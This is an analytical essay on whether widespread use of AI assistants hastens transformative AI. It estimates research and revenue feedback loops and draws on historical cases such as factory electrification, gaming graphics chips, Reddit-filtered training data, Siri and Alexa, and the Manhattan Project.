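The best available estimate is lower. Claude models gained 16 points after February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering, and Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that gain is about 9 per cent per point, since 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4. The loop strength is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

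The return to research is also uncertain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that algorithmic efficiency across all stages of development rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would make the return ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and raise the loop strength to about 1.2, above the threshold. However, the tenfold estimate fits poorly with the model's other numbers. If training computation grows four- to fivefold a year, as it has since 2010, a tenfold gain in efficiency should add 24 or 25 index points a year, and a threefold gain 16 to 18. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which is closer to the threefold estimate, though nobody outside the companies knows precisely how much computation recent models used.

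In a note for the research organisation METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### An illustration of the revenue loop

Cunningham and colleagues leave estimates of the economic loops to later work, but we can make a rough illustration from two published figures. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that the leading AI developer's annualised revenue had so far grown tenfold for every 15 index points. Taken at face value, this means ε(Y,C) is ln 10 / 15, or about 0.15. Multiplying by 6.5, the elasticity of capability to training computation, gives a loop strength of about 1.0.

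A 15-point gain in capability has coincided with a tenfold increase in revenue, and a tenfold increase in training computation adds about 15 points. If training spending grew in proportion to revenue and chip prices held steady, each gain would pay for another of the same size. Revenue could then keep capability growing at a steady rate without relying on AI researchers or user data.

The result is very different if Y is GDP. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues (2026). Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. At 14 points a year, the index would rise by 42 points in that time, so ε(Y,C) would be about 0.0002 and the loop strength about 0.001.

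People can easily confuse growth in the AI industry with growth in the whole economy. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that the economist Benjamin Moll suspects AI insiders predict explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own part of the technology industry to the whole economy. One company's revenue can grow tenfold while GDP barely moves, because its customers may be spending money they would otherwise have spent on something else.

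### Why the revenue figure is probably too high

The loop strength of 1.0 rests on a correlation over time between the index and AI revenue. Both have risen steadily, and any two series that do so will seem closely related. The same arithmetic would give a loop strength of about 0.3 for sales of an unrelated product that doubled every year. AI revenue also rises as companies hire sales staff, launch products and become better known, and as customers learn what to do with a model they already have. The AI Futures Project warns that its method ignores drivers such as profit margins and the share of computation that serves customers. It also expects revenue growth to slow to between five- and sevenfold a year. With the index rising 15 points a year, that would lower the loop strength to between 0.7 and 0.85.

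The implied loop strength also varies widely between companies. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue tripled in the year to August 2026, while Anthropic's grew ninefold during 2025. If both companies' models improved at the general pace of 14 points a year, OpenAI's growth implies a loop strength of about 0.5 and Anthropic's about 1.0. Part of the difference may come from customers who switched between rivals. A company that improves faster than its competitors can win their customers, but the whole industry cannot grow that way.

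Money may also increase capability. A company that raises funds because investors expect its sales to grow can train a better model and hire a larger sales force, so both capability and revenue rise. To isolate the effect of capability on revenue, a researcher would need changes in capability that were unrelated to demand, such as those caused by a training run that failed for technical reasons.

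Recent progress gives another reason for doubt. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If computation makes up the other two-thirds of research spending, the experiment loop's strength would be about 0.7, and the three loops would total about 2.3. A total that far above one should have produced visible acceleration by now, but the best index score has risen in a straight line for two years. At least one of the loops must therefore be weaker than estimated.

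Even a correct estimate of how capability affects revenue would not settle how much revenue affects capability, since several things can weaken the rest of the loop:

- Chip supply. If developers spend 10 per cent more and chip prices rise by 4 per cent as a result, they get only about 6 per cent more chips, and a loop strength of 1.0 falls to 0.6. Local opposition can have a similar effect by blocking data centres. It stopped at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.
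- The size of the economy. OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year in August 2026. Three more tenfold increases, which would take a little over six years if revenue kept tripling each year, would bring it to more than $40 trillion, well above the yearly output of the United States. Long before then, revenue could keep growing only if AI raised output itself, so ε(Y,C) would move towards its value for GDP.
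- Investor finance. Developers pay for much of their spending with investors' money. If investors supply half the budget and would do so whatever customers paid, a 10 per cent rise in revenue adds only 5 per cent to the budget and the loop is half as strong. If they invest because revenue is growing, customers' payments have a larger effect than the accounts show.

Revenue also takes time to turn into capability, because a developer must first order chips, build a data centre and train a model, which can take well over a year. Cunningham and colleagues concentrate on the research loop partly because the larger economic loops are slower.

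A feedback loop with a strength below one can still bring transformative AI closer. If the elasticities stay constant and the loops' strengths add up to S, which is below one, the model's equations imply that capability eventually grows 1/(1 − S) times as fast as it would without feedback. The research loop alone, at 0.59, multiplies growth by about 2.4. Adding a revenue loop of only 0.2 raises the multiple to about 4.8. Elasticities are unlikely to stay constant long enough for growth to reach these rates, but the arithmetic shows that a modest contribution from customers matters most when AI is already speeding up research. Evidence for a strong research loop is therefore not necessarily evidence against the claim that the spread of everyday assistants leads to transformative AI.

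### Narrow and broad capability

So far C has stood for both the ability to improve algorithms and the ability to do other useful work. Cunningham and colleagues separate these into *narrow* capability, C₁, which helps to improve algorithms, and *broad* capability, C₂, which raises economic output. Only C₁ feeds back into research, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while the rest of the economy changed little.

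For broad capability to accelerate as well, the condition has an additional term:

ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C₁) · ε(C₁,A) + (percentage change in ε(C₂,A) when A rises by 1 per cent) > 1

The last term is negative if each gain in efficiency adds less to broad capability than the one before. Suppose the research terms add up to 1.2 and this term is −0.4. Algorithmic efficiency then accelerates, but broad capability does not, because the total is only 0.8.

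This could happen because some work is much easier to check than other work. A computer can quickly test whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid, and AI can practise such tasks millions of times. Whether a manager handled a dispute well is harder to judge, and good examples may be scarce. Progress in narrow capability might later extend to other kinds of work, for example if an AI system working on benchmarks discovered a way to learn from far fewer examples.

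Even algorithms might improve only in spurts. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts the computation for that process almost to zero, the total falls by only about half. Progress then stalls until AI can improve the other process too.

Customers pay mainly for broad capability, so revenue would lag if only narrow capability accelerated. A laboratory could also run short of the data it needs for messy, hard-to-check work. Records of how people do such work with assistants could then help improve broad capability more than they help research. Public use of assistants might therefore contribute little to AI that designs better AI but a lot to AI that can run an office.

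### Models of the whole economy

Epoch AI built a larger simulation, *GATE* (2025), which users can run with their own assumptions. It has three modules. In the first, investment in chips and research produces effective computation, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms. In the second, effective computation determines what share of tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them. In the third, these workers combine with people and capital to produce output, some of which is reinvested in AI. Adjustment costs limit how quickly the economy can build chip factories and other capital.

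In *GATE*, economic growth helps improve AI. But a single imaginary planner chooses all investment to maximize consumption over time. If advanced AI is worth having, the planner will fund it from the whole economy's output, whether or not anyone has sold an assistant. The model therefore leaves out the financing problem that could make customers necessary in practice. One optional setting makes the planner undervalue research, and another makes investors uncertain about what AI will be able to do. *GATE* also doesn't include data as a separate input, so it cannot represent the user-data channel, and it omits productivity growth from sources other than AI.

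*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents another model, in which research in one sector can raise the productivity of research in others. It finds that growth becomes explosive if the technological feedback between research sectors and the economic feedback from output to research are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues took their method for adding up feedback loops from this work. In one simulation, AI does all software research but only 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, and growth heads towards infinity within six years. But the simulation starts from fully automated software research, so it does not estimate how much sales of assistants would help to reach that point.

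Calling such a result a "singularity" needs care. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, objects that the usual equation, Ȧ = kAʳ, allows nothing between exponential growth (r = 1) and growth to infinity in finite time (r > 1). Under Ȧ = A log A, A grows faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. He argues that reaching infinity in finite time also requires the generation time, the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes, to approach zero, which is especially hard to imagine for a loop that includes building a data centre.

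Ord adds that Davidson and colleagues model the efficiency of AI researchers, not their intelligence, so the explosion is one of labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticises a benchmark model on similar grounds. That model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher. If a larger number of researchers cannot make up for lower ability, cheaper copies of existing systems will not be enough, and a developer will need AI that can do new kinds of research task.

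### Broad automation or research automation

In all these models, AI can affect growth both by doing research and by doing ordinary work. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that ordinary work will matter more than research at every stage. They expect several waves of job automation before AI brings explosive growth in science or the economy.

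Erdil and Barnett begin with historical growth in the United States, where output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022. Total factor productivity, the part that more capital and better-trained workers do not explain, contributed about 0.8 points of this. They attribute about 0.4 points to private and public research together, roughly 20 per cent of the growth in output per hour. About half of the growth in output per hour came from capital deepening, or more equipment and buildings per worker. They also estimate that a 1 per cent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 per cent, around five times the effect of a 1 per cent increase in research.

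These shares probably understate the contribution of research. In the standard growth model of the economist Robert Solow, firms keep adding capital per worker only because better technology keeps making it worthwhile. So all long-run growth in output per worker comes from total factor productivity, and the same figures would put the share of research at a half instead of a fifth. Erdil and Barnett consider a related objection, that research has large benefits the data miss. They reply that even if research explained all productivity growth, published estimates imply that its effect on output would be only about half that of labour.

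Historical shares also come from a period when human researchers were scarce and expensive, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if research effort increased a hundredfold in a few years. Erdil and Barnett argue that AI research would then run short of experiments. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is about 0.7. If the same value held for researchers and experiments, and both started out equally important, unlimited researchers with a fixed supply of experiments could raise research output only about fivefold. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that no good estimate exists for AI research itself.

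Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* rates the software loop more highly, giving it about a 50 per cent chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. It puts the chance at about 65 per cent for AI that improves chip technology and 80 per cent for AI that expands chip production. Expanding chip production requires AI to work throughout a physical industry, which is closer to what Erdil and Barnett describe than to a closed laboratory. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research would speed up the transformation but might not be enough by itself.

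Researchers also disagree about which jobs AI will take over first. Erdil and Barnett judged that, of 14 tasks a medical scientist does, only six needed abstract reasoning alone. The others involved work such as handling tissue samples and toxic materials. They conclude that AI able to do all of a researcher's job could already do most other jobs. This argument fits AI research less well, because its experiments run mostly on computers, few rules restrict it, and automating it could save high salaries. AI companies also know the work first-hand and hold detailed records of it. But running a long research project still requires planning and judgement that an assistant may lack.

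Broad automation in these arguments means machines that replace labour across the economy, including in factories. An assistant that helps an accountant write emails automates far less than that. So even if Erdil and Barnett are right about where most of the value lies, it does not follow that today's assistants are transformative.

They expect AI progress to come mainly from larger computing infrastructure, which somebody has to pay for, and less from clever research. They also think AI companies will earn more from systems that can browse the internet, operate office software and carry out standard office tasks than from expert reasoners for scientists. If companies pursue that revenue, customers will influence both which abilities developers build and how quickly they can afford to build them.

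## Historical cases: electricity, computers, graphics chips and voice assistants

Growth models of AI need an estimate of how much customers' spending improves the technology, and nobody has a reliable one. Past technologies offer another kind of evidence. For each, we can ask whether mass use of a modest product helped bring about a much larger change, and whether users contributed money, experience, equipment or data.

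### Customers in general-purpose technology theory

Most economists who write about AI borrow a theory from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies* (1995). The paper defines a general purpose technology by three properties: many sectors use it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions in those sectors.

Their model has two sides. One industry makes the technology and chooses its quality, z. Each industry *a* that applies the technology chooses how far to develop its own methods, Tₐ. If Vₐ(z, Tₐ) is the value that industry *a* gets, the main assumption is

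∂²Vₐ/∂z∂Tₐ > 0

The better the technology, the more users gain from improving their own methods. A better motor gives a mill owner more reason to redesign the mill. Owners of redesigned mills buy more motors, and the larger market gives motor makers more reason to improve them. In this theory, use feeds back into capability, which is a reason to expect that public use adds something to progress.

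Neither side collects the whole benefit. The motor maker ignores any gain to the mill that it can't charge for, and the mill ignores how its orders help pay for better motors in printing works. Both therefore invest less, and later, than would be best for everyone. A large, dependable early buyer can ease the problem. The theory requires a big market, but a military can provide one for a while in place of consumers. The economist John Tilton reported in 1971 that the American government had bought every integrated circuit the country produced in 1962, mostly for missiles and spacecraft. By 1968 its share was 37 per cent, and the average price had fallen from $50 to $2.33.

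Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, judged that AI could meet all three criteria for a general purpose technology. That may be less informative than it sounds, because economists have applied the label widely. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, discussed a list that ran from the waterwheel to lasers and the internet, and doubted that history had been long enough for so many separate revolutions. Economists also tend to apply the label once a technology has succeeded, so it is a poor guide to which new technologies will succeed.

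### Electricity in factories

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882. By 1899, according to *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990), only 3 per cent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that the motors' share of that power reached 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929.

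Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was working, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Manufacturers replaced this system in stages:

- *Electric line-shaft drive* put a large motor in place of the steam engine and changed nothing else. At a mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms.
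- *Group drive* gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so one workshop could run while the others stood idle.
- *Unit drive* put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts.

Early buyers hoped mainly to save fuel. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel for power made up 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of making a product, so the saving was at most about 0.75 per cent of that cost. The gains from unit drive were much larger. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, let in daylight and add a department without rehanging the shafts. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Enthusiasts presumably supplied many of those reports, but even a quarter of that gain would far exceed the saving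 on coal.

It took so long partly because few owners would scrap a working factory to build one planned around electric motors. Machine tools also needed redesigning. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range for unit drive. Unit drive became the usual method only after the First World War, and an engineer at General Electric still recommended group drive for many uses in 1926.

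These dates support the idea that diffusion can have an effect of its own. Westinghouse began selling the alternating-current motor in 1892, and engineers were debating unit drive by 1895, yet productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Motors, power stations and tools also improved in the meantime, so diffusion was not the only change. But most of the delay came from learning how to use the technology and waiting for old buildings to wear out.

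Customers also improved the technology. Edison's company encouraged factories to install motors because motors would use power by day and lamps by night, so the same generators could serve both at little extra cost. Steam turbines later made electricity much cheaper, but only in large stations with enough demand to keep them running. Power companies therefore merged their networks and looked for more customers. From 1905, Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering work for free. More customers meant larger stations and cheaper power, which attracted more customers.

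It is much less clear that households started this loop. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity, and most homes still had no electric light. Firms with a strong commercial reason to use motors adopted them before electricity had a mass market. Public networks mattered more in the following decade, when they brought power to small firms that could not afford a generator.

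As manufacturers learned to use group drive, the intermediate stage, they shortened the shafts and removed the secondary ones, which took them part of the way to unit drive. But a factory with a working group system had less reason to replace it. The same could be true of firms that build their routines around today's chatbots.

David and Wright estimate that manufacturing output relative to labour and capital grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests shared causes. They name electrification and the end of mass immigration from Europe, which had brought in more than a million people a year before 1914. Inflation-adjusted hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, so firms had a strong reason to use labour better.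 Anyone who credits electrification with the entire surge will overestimate what a similar technology would do in a different labour market.

The surge was also smaller in the economy as a whole. Total factor productivity rose by about 76 per cent over the decade in manufacturing but by 22 per cent in the private economy, or about 2 per cent a year. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that the trend growth of GDP per head in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3 per cent a year, even with electricity and computers. Electrification therefore shows, by definition, that diffusion can produce a change on the scale of electricity, but it gives no example of faster change.

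### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour had grown by 3.4 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973, but *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives only 1.2 per cent a year for 1979 to 1997, when computers were spreading through offices. In his 1990 article, David answered Solow by arguing that someone who looked for the effects of electric motors in 1900 would also have been disappointed, but would have been wrong to give up on them.

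Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, as his comparison suggested it might, but the improvement was brief. In slides also titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, Syverson (2022) reported that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. In Australia, it fell from 2.2 per cent a year in 1995–2004 to 1.2 per cent in 2005–2021. Smartphones and fast internet access spread to most people in rich countries during this slowdown.

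Brynjolfsson and his co-authors offer a partial explanation. Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a year, then moves ten of them to redesigning its processes around a new technology. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. But the ten workers have produced a better way of working, which the national accounts don't record as output. A few years later the firm makes 115 units with the same 100 workers. Measured productivity then rises too much, because part of the increase is a return on the uncounted investment. On a graph, the error dips and then climbs, roughly like a letter J. It disappears in the long run, once investment and the stock of these hidden assets have settled down.

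Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the size of hidden assets. If investors value a firm at three dollars more for each additional dollar of computers it owns, the other two dollars should reflect training, new processes and the adjustment costs that a competitor would have to pay to catch up. Using this method, they found that American total factor productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004. The published article, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), gives 15.9 per cent for the end of 2017.

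The difference between those two figures adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over the 13 years, which is a useful correction but too small to turn a slowdown into a boom. Share prices can also be high because a company has little competition or investors are too optimistic, and the method then counts intangible assets that do not exist.

People often cite the J-curve to explain why AI has had little measured effect so far. The explanation is reasonable, but weak productivity figures cannot confirm it, because a technology that will never raise productivity would produce the same figures in its early years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention the rival view, which they associate with the economist Robert Gordon, that the promise of current technology is unfounded. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to check whether firms are investing in retraining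 people and redesigning work, and whether the firms that began earliest are now ahead. In 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the effect of AI-related assets was small but growing.

Mass-market demand helped to produce better computers. Intel's first microprocessor, which went on sale in 1971, grew out of an order from Busicom, a Japanese maker of desktop calculators. An office product led to the kind of chip that personal computers were built around, although defence buyers had paid for much of the earlier work on chips.

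### Diffusion and the wealth of nations

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, used the theory of general-purpose technologies to explain why some countries overtake others. He argued that spreading a general-purpose technology across the whole economy matters more than inventing it or leading the industry that makes it. This differs from a common view that a country rises by dominating the newest industries.

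Ding compared the two explanations in three periods. He attributes Britain's advantage in the first industrial revolution to the spread of iron machinery through many trades and to a large supply of mechanics who could install and adapt it. In the second industrial revolution, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States overtook Britain because its manufacturers widely adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. Ding thinks electricity spread too late to explain the American rise, which fits Devine's figure that electricity supplied 25 per cent of the power driving factory machinery in 1909. In the third, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips during the 1980s, and many people expected it to become the leading economy. But computers spread more widely through American industry, and American universities trained more people in software.

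He argues that the common factor is "skill infrastructure", the schools and professional bodies that produce large numbers of competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. The Gradient cites supporting work by the economists Comin and Mestieri, who found that differences in how intensively countries used new technologies explained a large part of their income differences during the twentieth century.

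Ding's evidence covers only three periods, and other things changed in each of them. Japan's property and stock markets crashed in the early 1990s, and the United States had a huge domestic market and abundant resources throughout the second period. His theory is also about which country benefits from a technology that already exists. If he is right, a country whose firms and schools use AI well may gain more than the country that hosts the best laboratory. That would support the sufficiency claim, at least for changes on the scale of electricity, but it would provide little evidence about whether wide use makes the next system more capable.

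### Graphics chips made for games

Graphics chips are the best example of a consumer product that advanced AI, and they did so by accident. To draw a moving scene, a video game must repeat similar calculations for a huge number of points on the screen, many times a second. Companies such as Nvidia therefore made graphics chips with many small processing units that work at the same time, and gamers paid for their development. These chips also suit AI research because training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which can be split into many similar calculations.

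Nvidia then made the hardware easier to use for other purposes. Scientists had been running calculations on graphics cards by formatting their data as images. In 2006 Nvidia announced CUDA, a system that let programmers use the cards for general computation in a version of C. It supported CUDA on ordinary gaming cards as well as professional ones. The company intended CUDA more for scientific and engineering computing than for neural networks. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng reported that a graphics chip trained one kind of network up to 70 times faster than an ordinary dual-core processor.

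The result that persuaded most of the field came in 2012. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered an image-recognition contest with a network later known as AlexNet, which had 60 million parameters. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs for five to six days, using two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards that cost about $500 each when new. Neither card had enough memory for the whole network, so they split it between the two. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry.

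AlexNet's result was a large improvement, but it was only a little over three years ahead of the contest's earlier trend. The best error rates in 2010 and 2011 were 28.2 and 25.8 per cent, and at that pace the 2012 winner would have scored about 23.4 per cent. The three-year estimate is uncertain because the trend is based on only two earlier results.

Video games probably brought the deep learning breakthrough forward by some years and allowed a university group to make it, but they were not strictly necessary. In 2012, Quoc Le and colleagues at Google trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines with 16,000 ordinary processor cores. A year later, Adam Coates and colleagues showed that three machines with graphics chips could train a network of that size in a couple of days. A rich company could evidently have continued without gaming hardware, at much greater cost, but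 graduate students with $1,000 could not have. Even the ordinary processors Google used were cheap because millions of people had bought personal computers.

Assistants could have a similar effect through their demand for chips. Chip makers that earn more from companies serving chatbot users can spend more on designing the next chip, which any laboratory can then buy. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model predicts this kind of spillover. This spillover also makes the history of a single company misleading, because a laboratory with no customers of its own may still depend on other companies' customers.

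### Text and pictures from ordinary web users

The training data had a similar origin. AlexNet learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers had gathered from the web, many of them posted by ordinary people. The researchers then paid a large online workforce to check the labels.

To train GPT-2, OpenAI needed a lot of reasonably good text. Alec Radford and colleagues (2019) report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they collected web pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links that had earned at least three "karma" points, a score based on other users' votes. This left about 8 million documents, chosen in effect by people who voted for their own amusement and did not know they were selecting text for a language model.

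OpenAI relied on those votes again for GPT-3 in 2020. An enlarged collection of Reddit-linked pages made up less than 4 per cent of the available text, measured in tokens, but the developers sampled it so often that it supplied 22 per cent of the training text. They also used the earlier collection as examples of good text to train a filter, which they applied to a much larger crawl of the web.

Mass use of modest products such as forums, blogs and photo-sharing sites clearly mattered here. It is hard to imagine GPT-3 if only universities and armies had had the internet. But no AI assistant had to be on sale, and OpenAI needed no users of its own to benefit from what Reddit's users had done. The case therefore supports the broad claim that everyday computing led to capable AI more than it supports the narrower claim about assistants. The text had also built up over decades. Once a developer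 has trained on it, more capability has to come from somewhere else, and a new service that merely attracts users may not add much of value.

### Siri and Alexa

The voice assistants of the 2010s are a direct test of whether mass use of an assistant makes AI more capable. They had hundreds of millions of users but did not lead to the systems that later replaced them.

Siri came out of CALO, a programme to build an office assistant that could learn. DARPA, the American military's research agency, funded CALO from 2003 to 2008. The research institute SRI International led it, and more than 300 researchers took part. SRI set up Siri as a separate company in 2007. Siri released an iPhone app in February 2010, Apple bought the company two months later, and in October 2011 Apple made Siri part of the iPhone 4S. Apple said that by January 2018 people were actively using Siri on more than 500 million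 devices.

Amazon launched Alexa with its Echo speaker in November 2014. Amazon had sold more than 100 million Alexa devices by January 2019 and counted 600 million in February 2025. It priced the speakers low, hoping people would shop by voice, but most owners asked for music, timers and the weather. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2024 that Amazon's devices business had lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021, according to internal documents. That business also included Kindle readers and television devices, so the figure is not Alexa's loss alone. *Business Insider* reported in 2022 that the division responsible for Alexa had lost more than $3 billion in one quarter.

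Use did little for these assistants' general ability because someone had to write code for each new kind of task. When a user asked for a ten-minute timer, one program turned the speech into text. Another chose the most likely request, "set a timer", from a list that engineers had prepared, and picked out the detail "ten minutes". A fixed piece of code then started the timer. A million more timer requests could help the first two programs make fewer mistakes, but they could not enable Alexa to draft a contract.

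The data did help within those limits. In 2019 the Amazon researchers Sree Hari Krishnan Parthasarathi and Nikko Strom described training a speech recogniser on a million hours of unlabelled recordings as well as 7,000 hours that people had transcribed. The unlabelled recordings reduced word errors by roughly 10 to 20 per cent. This fits Drexler's view that users improve applications more than basic methods.

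Those methods came from elsewhere. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind current language models, in 2017 and tested it on translation. OpenAI trained a series of transformers on web text, then released ChatGPT in 2022. In February 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, a new version of Alexa that runs on several language models, including Amazon's own and Anthropic's Claude. Apple promised a more capable Siri in June 2024 and postponed it in March 2025. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that the next version of Siri would be based on Google's Gemini models.

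Alexa and Siri show that having many users isn't enough to make an assistant generally capable. They are weaker evidence about chatbots because many people pay for chatbots directly, whereas Alexa lost money despite its huge audience. A correction to a chatbot can also improve its other uses, which was impossible for the voice assistants because each task had its own code.

The successful route also involved mass markets. Google could afford the research that produced the transformer because billions of people used its search engine and advertisers paid to reach them. The money came from an everyday product, though not from an assistant. Once better models existed, Amazon could deliver them through speakers that people already owned. The first voice assistants provided a ready-made way to reach customers, which speeds up diffusion, but contributed very little to the capability that made the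 new version worth having.

### The atomic bomb and other sudden jumps

Governments have sometimes produced a radically new capability without any customers. German chemists found evidence of nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945, before any weaker nuclear product had gone on sale. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, cost about $2 billion at the time and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak.

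The Manhattan Project still depended on industries that had grown by serving ordinary customers. The chemical company DuPont built the plutonium works at Hanford. The uranium plants at Oak Ridge needed enormous amounts of electricity, and their planners chose a site within reach of the Tennessee Valley Authority's public power network. A project that doesn't need customers for its own product can thus still rely heavily on suppliers that do. The same would be true of an AI laboratory that bought chips and electricity, even if it sold nothing.

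The atomic bomb suited a directed project for two reasons. Physicists could calculate in advance that a chain reaction was likely to work and roughly how much material it would need, so a government knew what it was paying for. And an army at war cared little about price. AI developers can extrapolate how models improve with more computation, but they have no comparable theory of what would be enough to automate most work. Without such a theory, paying customers may help simply by showing that partial progress is worth something. The bomb also changed warfare much more than the economy. According to The Gradient, nuclear power's share of the world's energy has stagnated since the 1990s.

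The research group AI Impacts collected historical trends in technology to find out how common sudden jumps are, and reported the results in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The group measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a record of 600 units has been rising by two units a year and five years later it reaches 800, the gain of 200 units is worth 100 years of progress. Since only five years have passed, the jump is 95 years. The group classed jumps of 10 to 100 years as moderate and longer ones as large. It called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new value to be a definite departure from it.

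The researchers studied 38 trends in 21 areas. In 20 of the trends, they found a total of 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of previous progress. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the trends (32 per cent). One event was the atomic bomb, which increased the energy released per unit of weight by as much as about 7,000 years of previous progress would have. It did not clearly make explosives cheaper for a given effect. Chess programs showed no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018, and neither did AlexNet.

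These frequencies are too high for technology in general. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the results as a loose upper limit because the researchers began with about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been sudden. Another survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found 12 "big" jumps among 50 technologies. If a third of those jumps would pass the stricter test for large and robust jumps, as its author supposes, the rate is 8 per cent. The counts also depend on how one draws the earlier trend. Royal Navy warship tonnage shows 11 jumps if one assumes linear or exponential progress, and none if one fits a curve that steepens faster.

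The kind of measure that jumped may be more informative than the number of jumps. Large jumps appeared in 11 of 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a building's height, but in none of the six that tracked how well a product did its main job. People can build a tower far taller than its predecessors if they want one badly enough, but making a product suddenly much more useful is apparently harder. This gives some support to Christiano's view that weaker but still valuable AI will come before the strongest systems.

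The study recorded how quickly a measure changed but not who paid, so it provides no direct evidence about customers. Some jumps were commercial. A private company laid the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858 to connect land networks that already had paying users, and the cable advanced the speed of messages by the equivalent of more than 2,000 years of earlier progress. A sudden jump is therefore not evidence that a technology developed without a market.

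AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that new software usually doesn't have a sudden effect, even though a developer can copy it onto millions of machines almost at once, because those machines already run something slightly worse. People switch gradually to a new audio player, for example, because the old one still works. By the same reasoning, the more widely people use assistants, the smaller the immediate change when a better system arrives. Assistants could therefore make the arrival of transformative AI more gradual without making it sooner.

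### How much a few chosen cases can settle

Historians usually study technologies that succeeded. A fair test of whether modest products lead to large changes would also include those that led nowhere, which are much harder to list. Alexa is a well-known example only because Amazon is a well-known company. Nobody has sampled widely used products by a fixed rule and counted how many later contributed to something transformative.

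It is difficult to say what would have happened without a technology, even a famously successful one. The economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the nineteenth-century American economy would have grown without railways. He concluded that railways, which look indispensable to that growth, had added little because canals and roads were only somewhat worse. This question has been studied much less for graphics chips, and the comparison with Google's processors is only a rough substitute for such an estimate.

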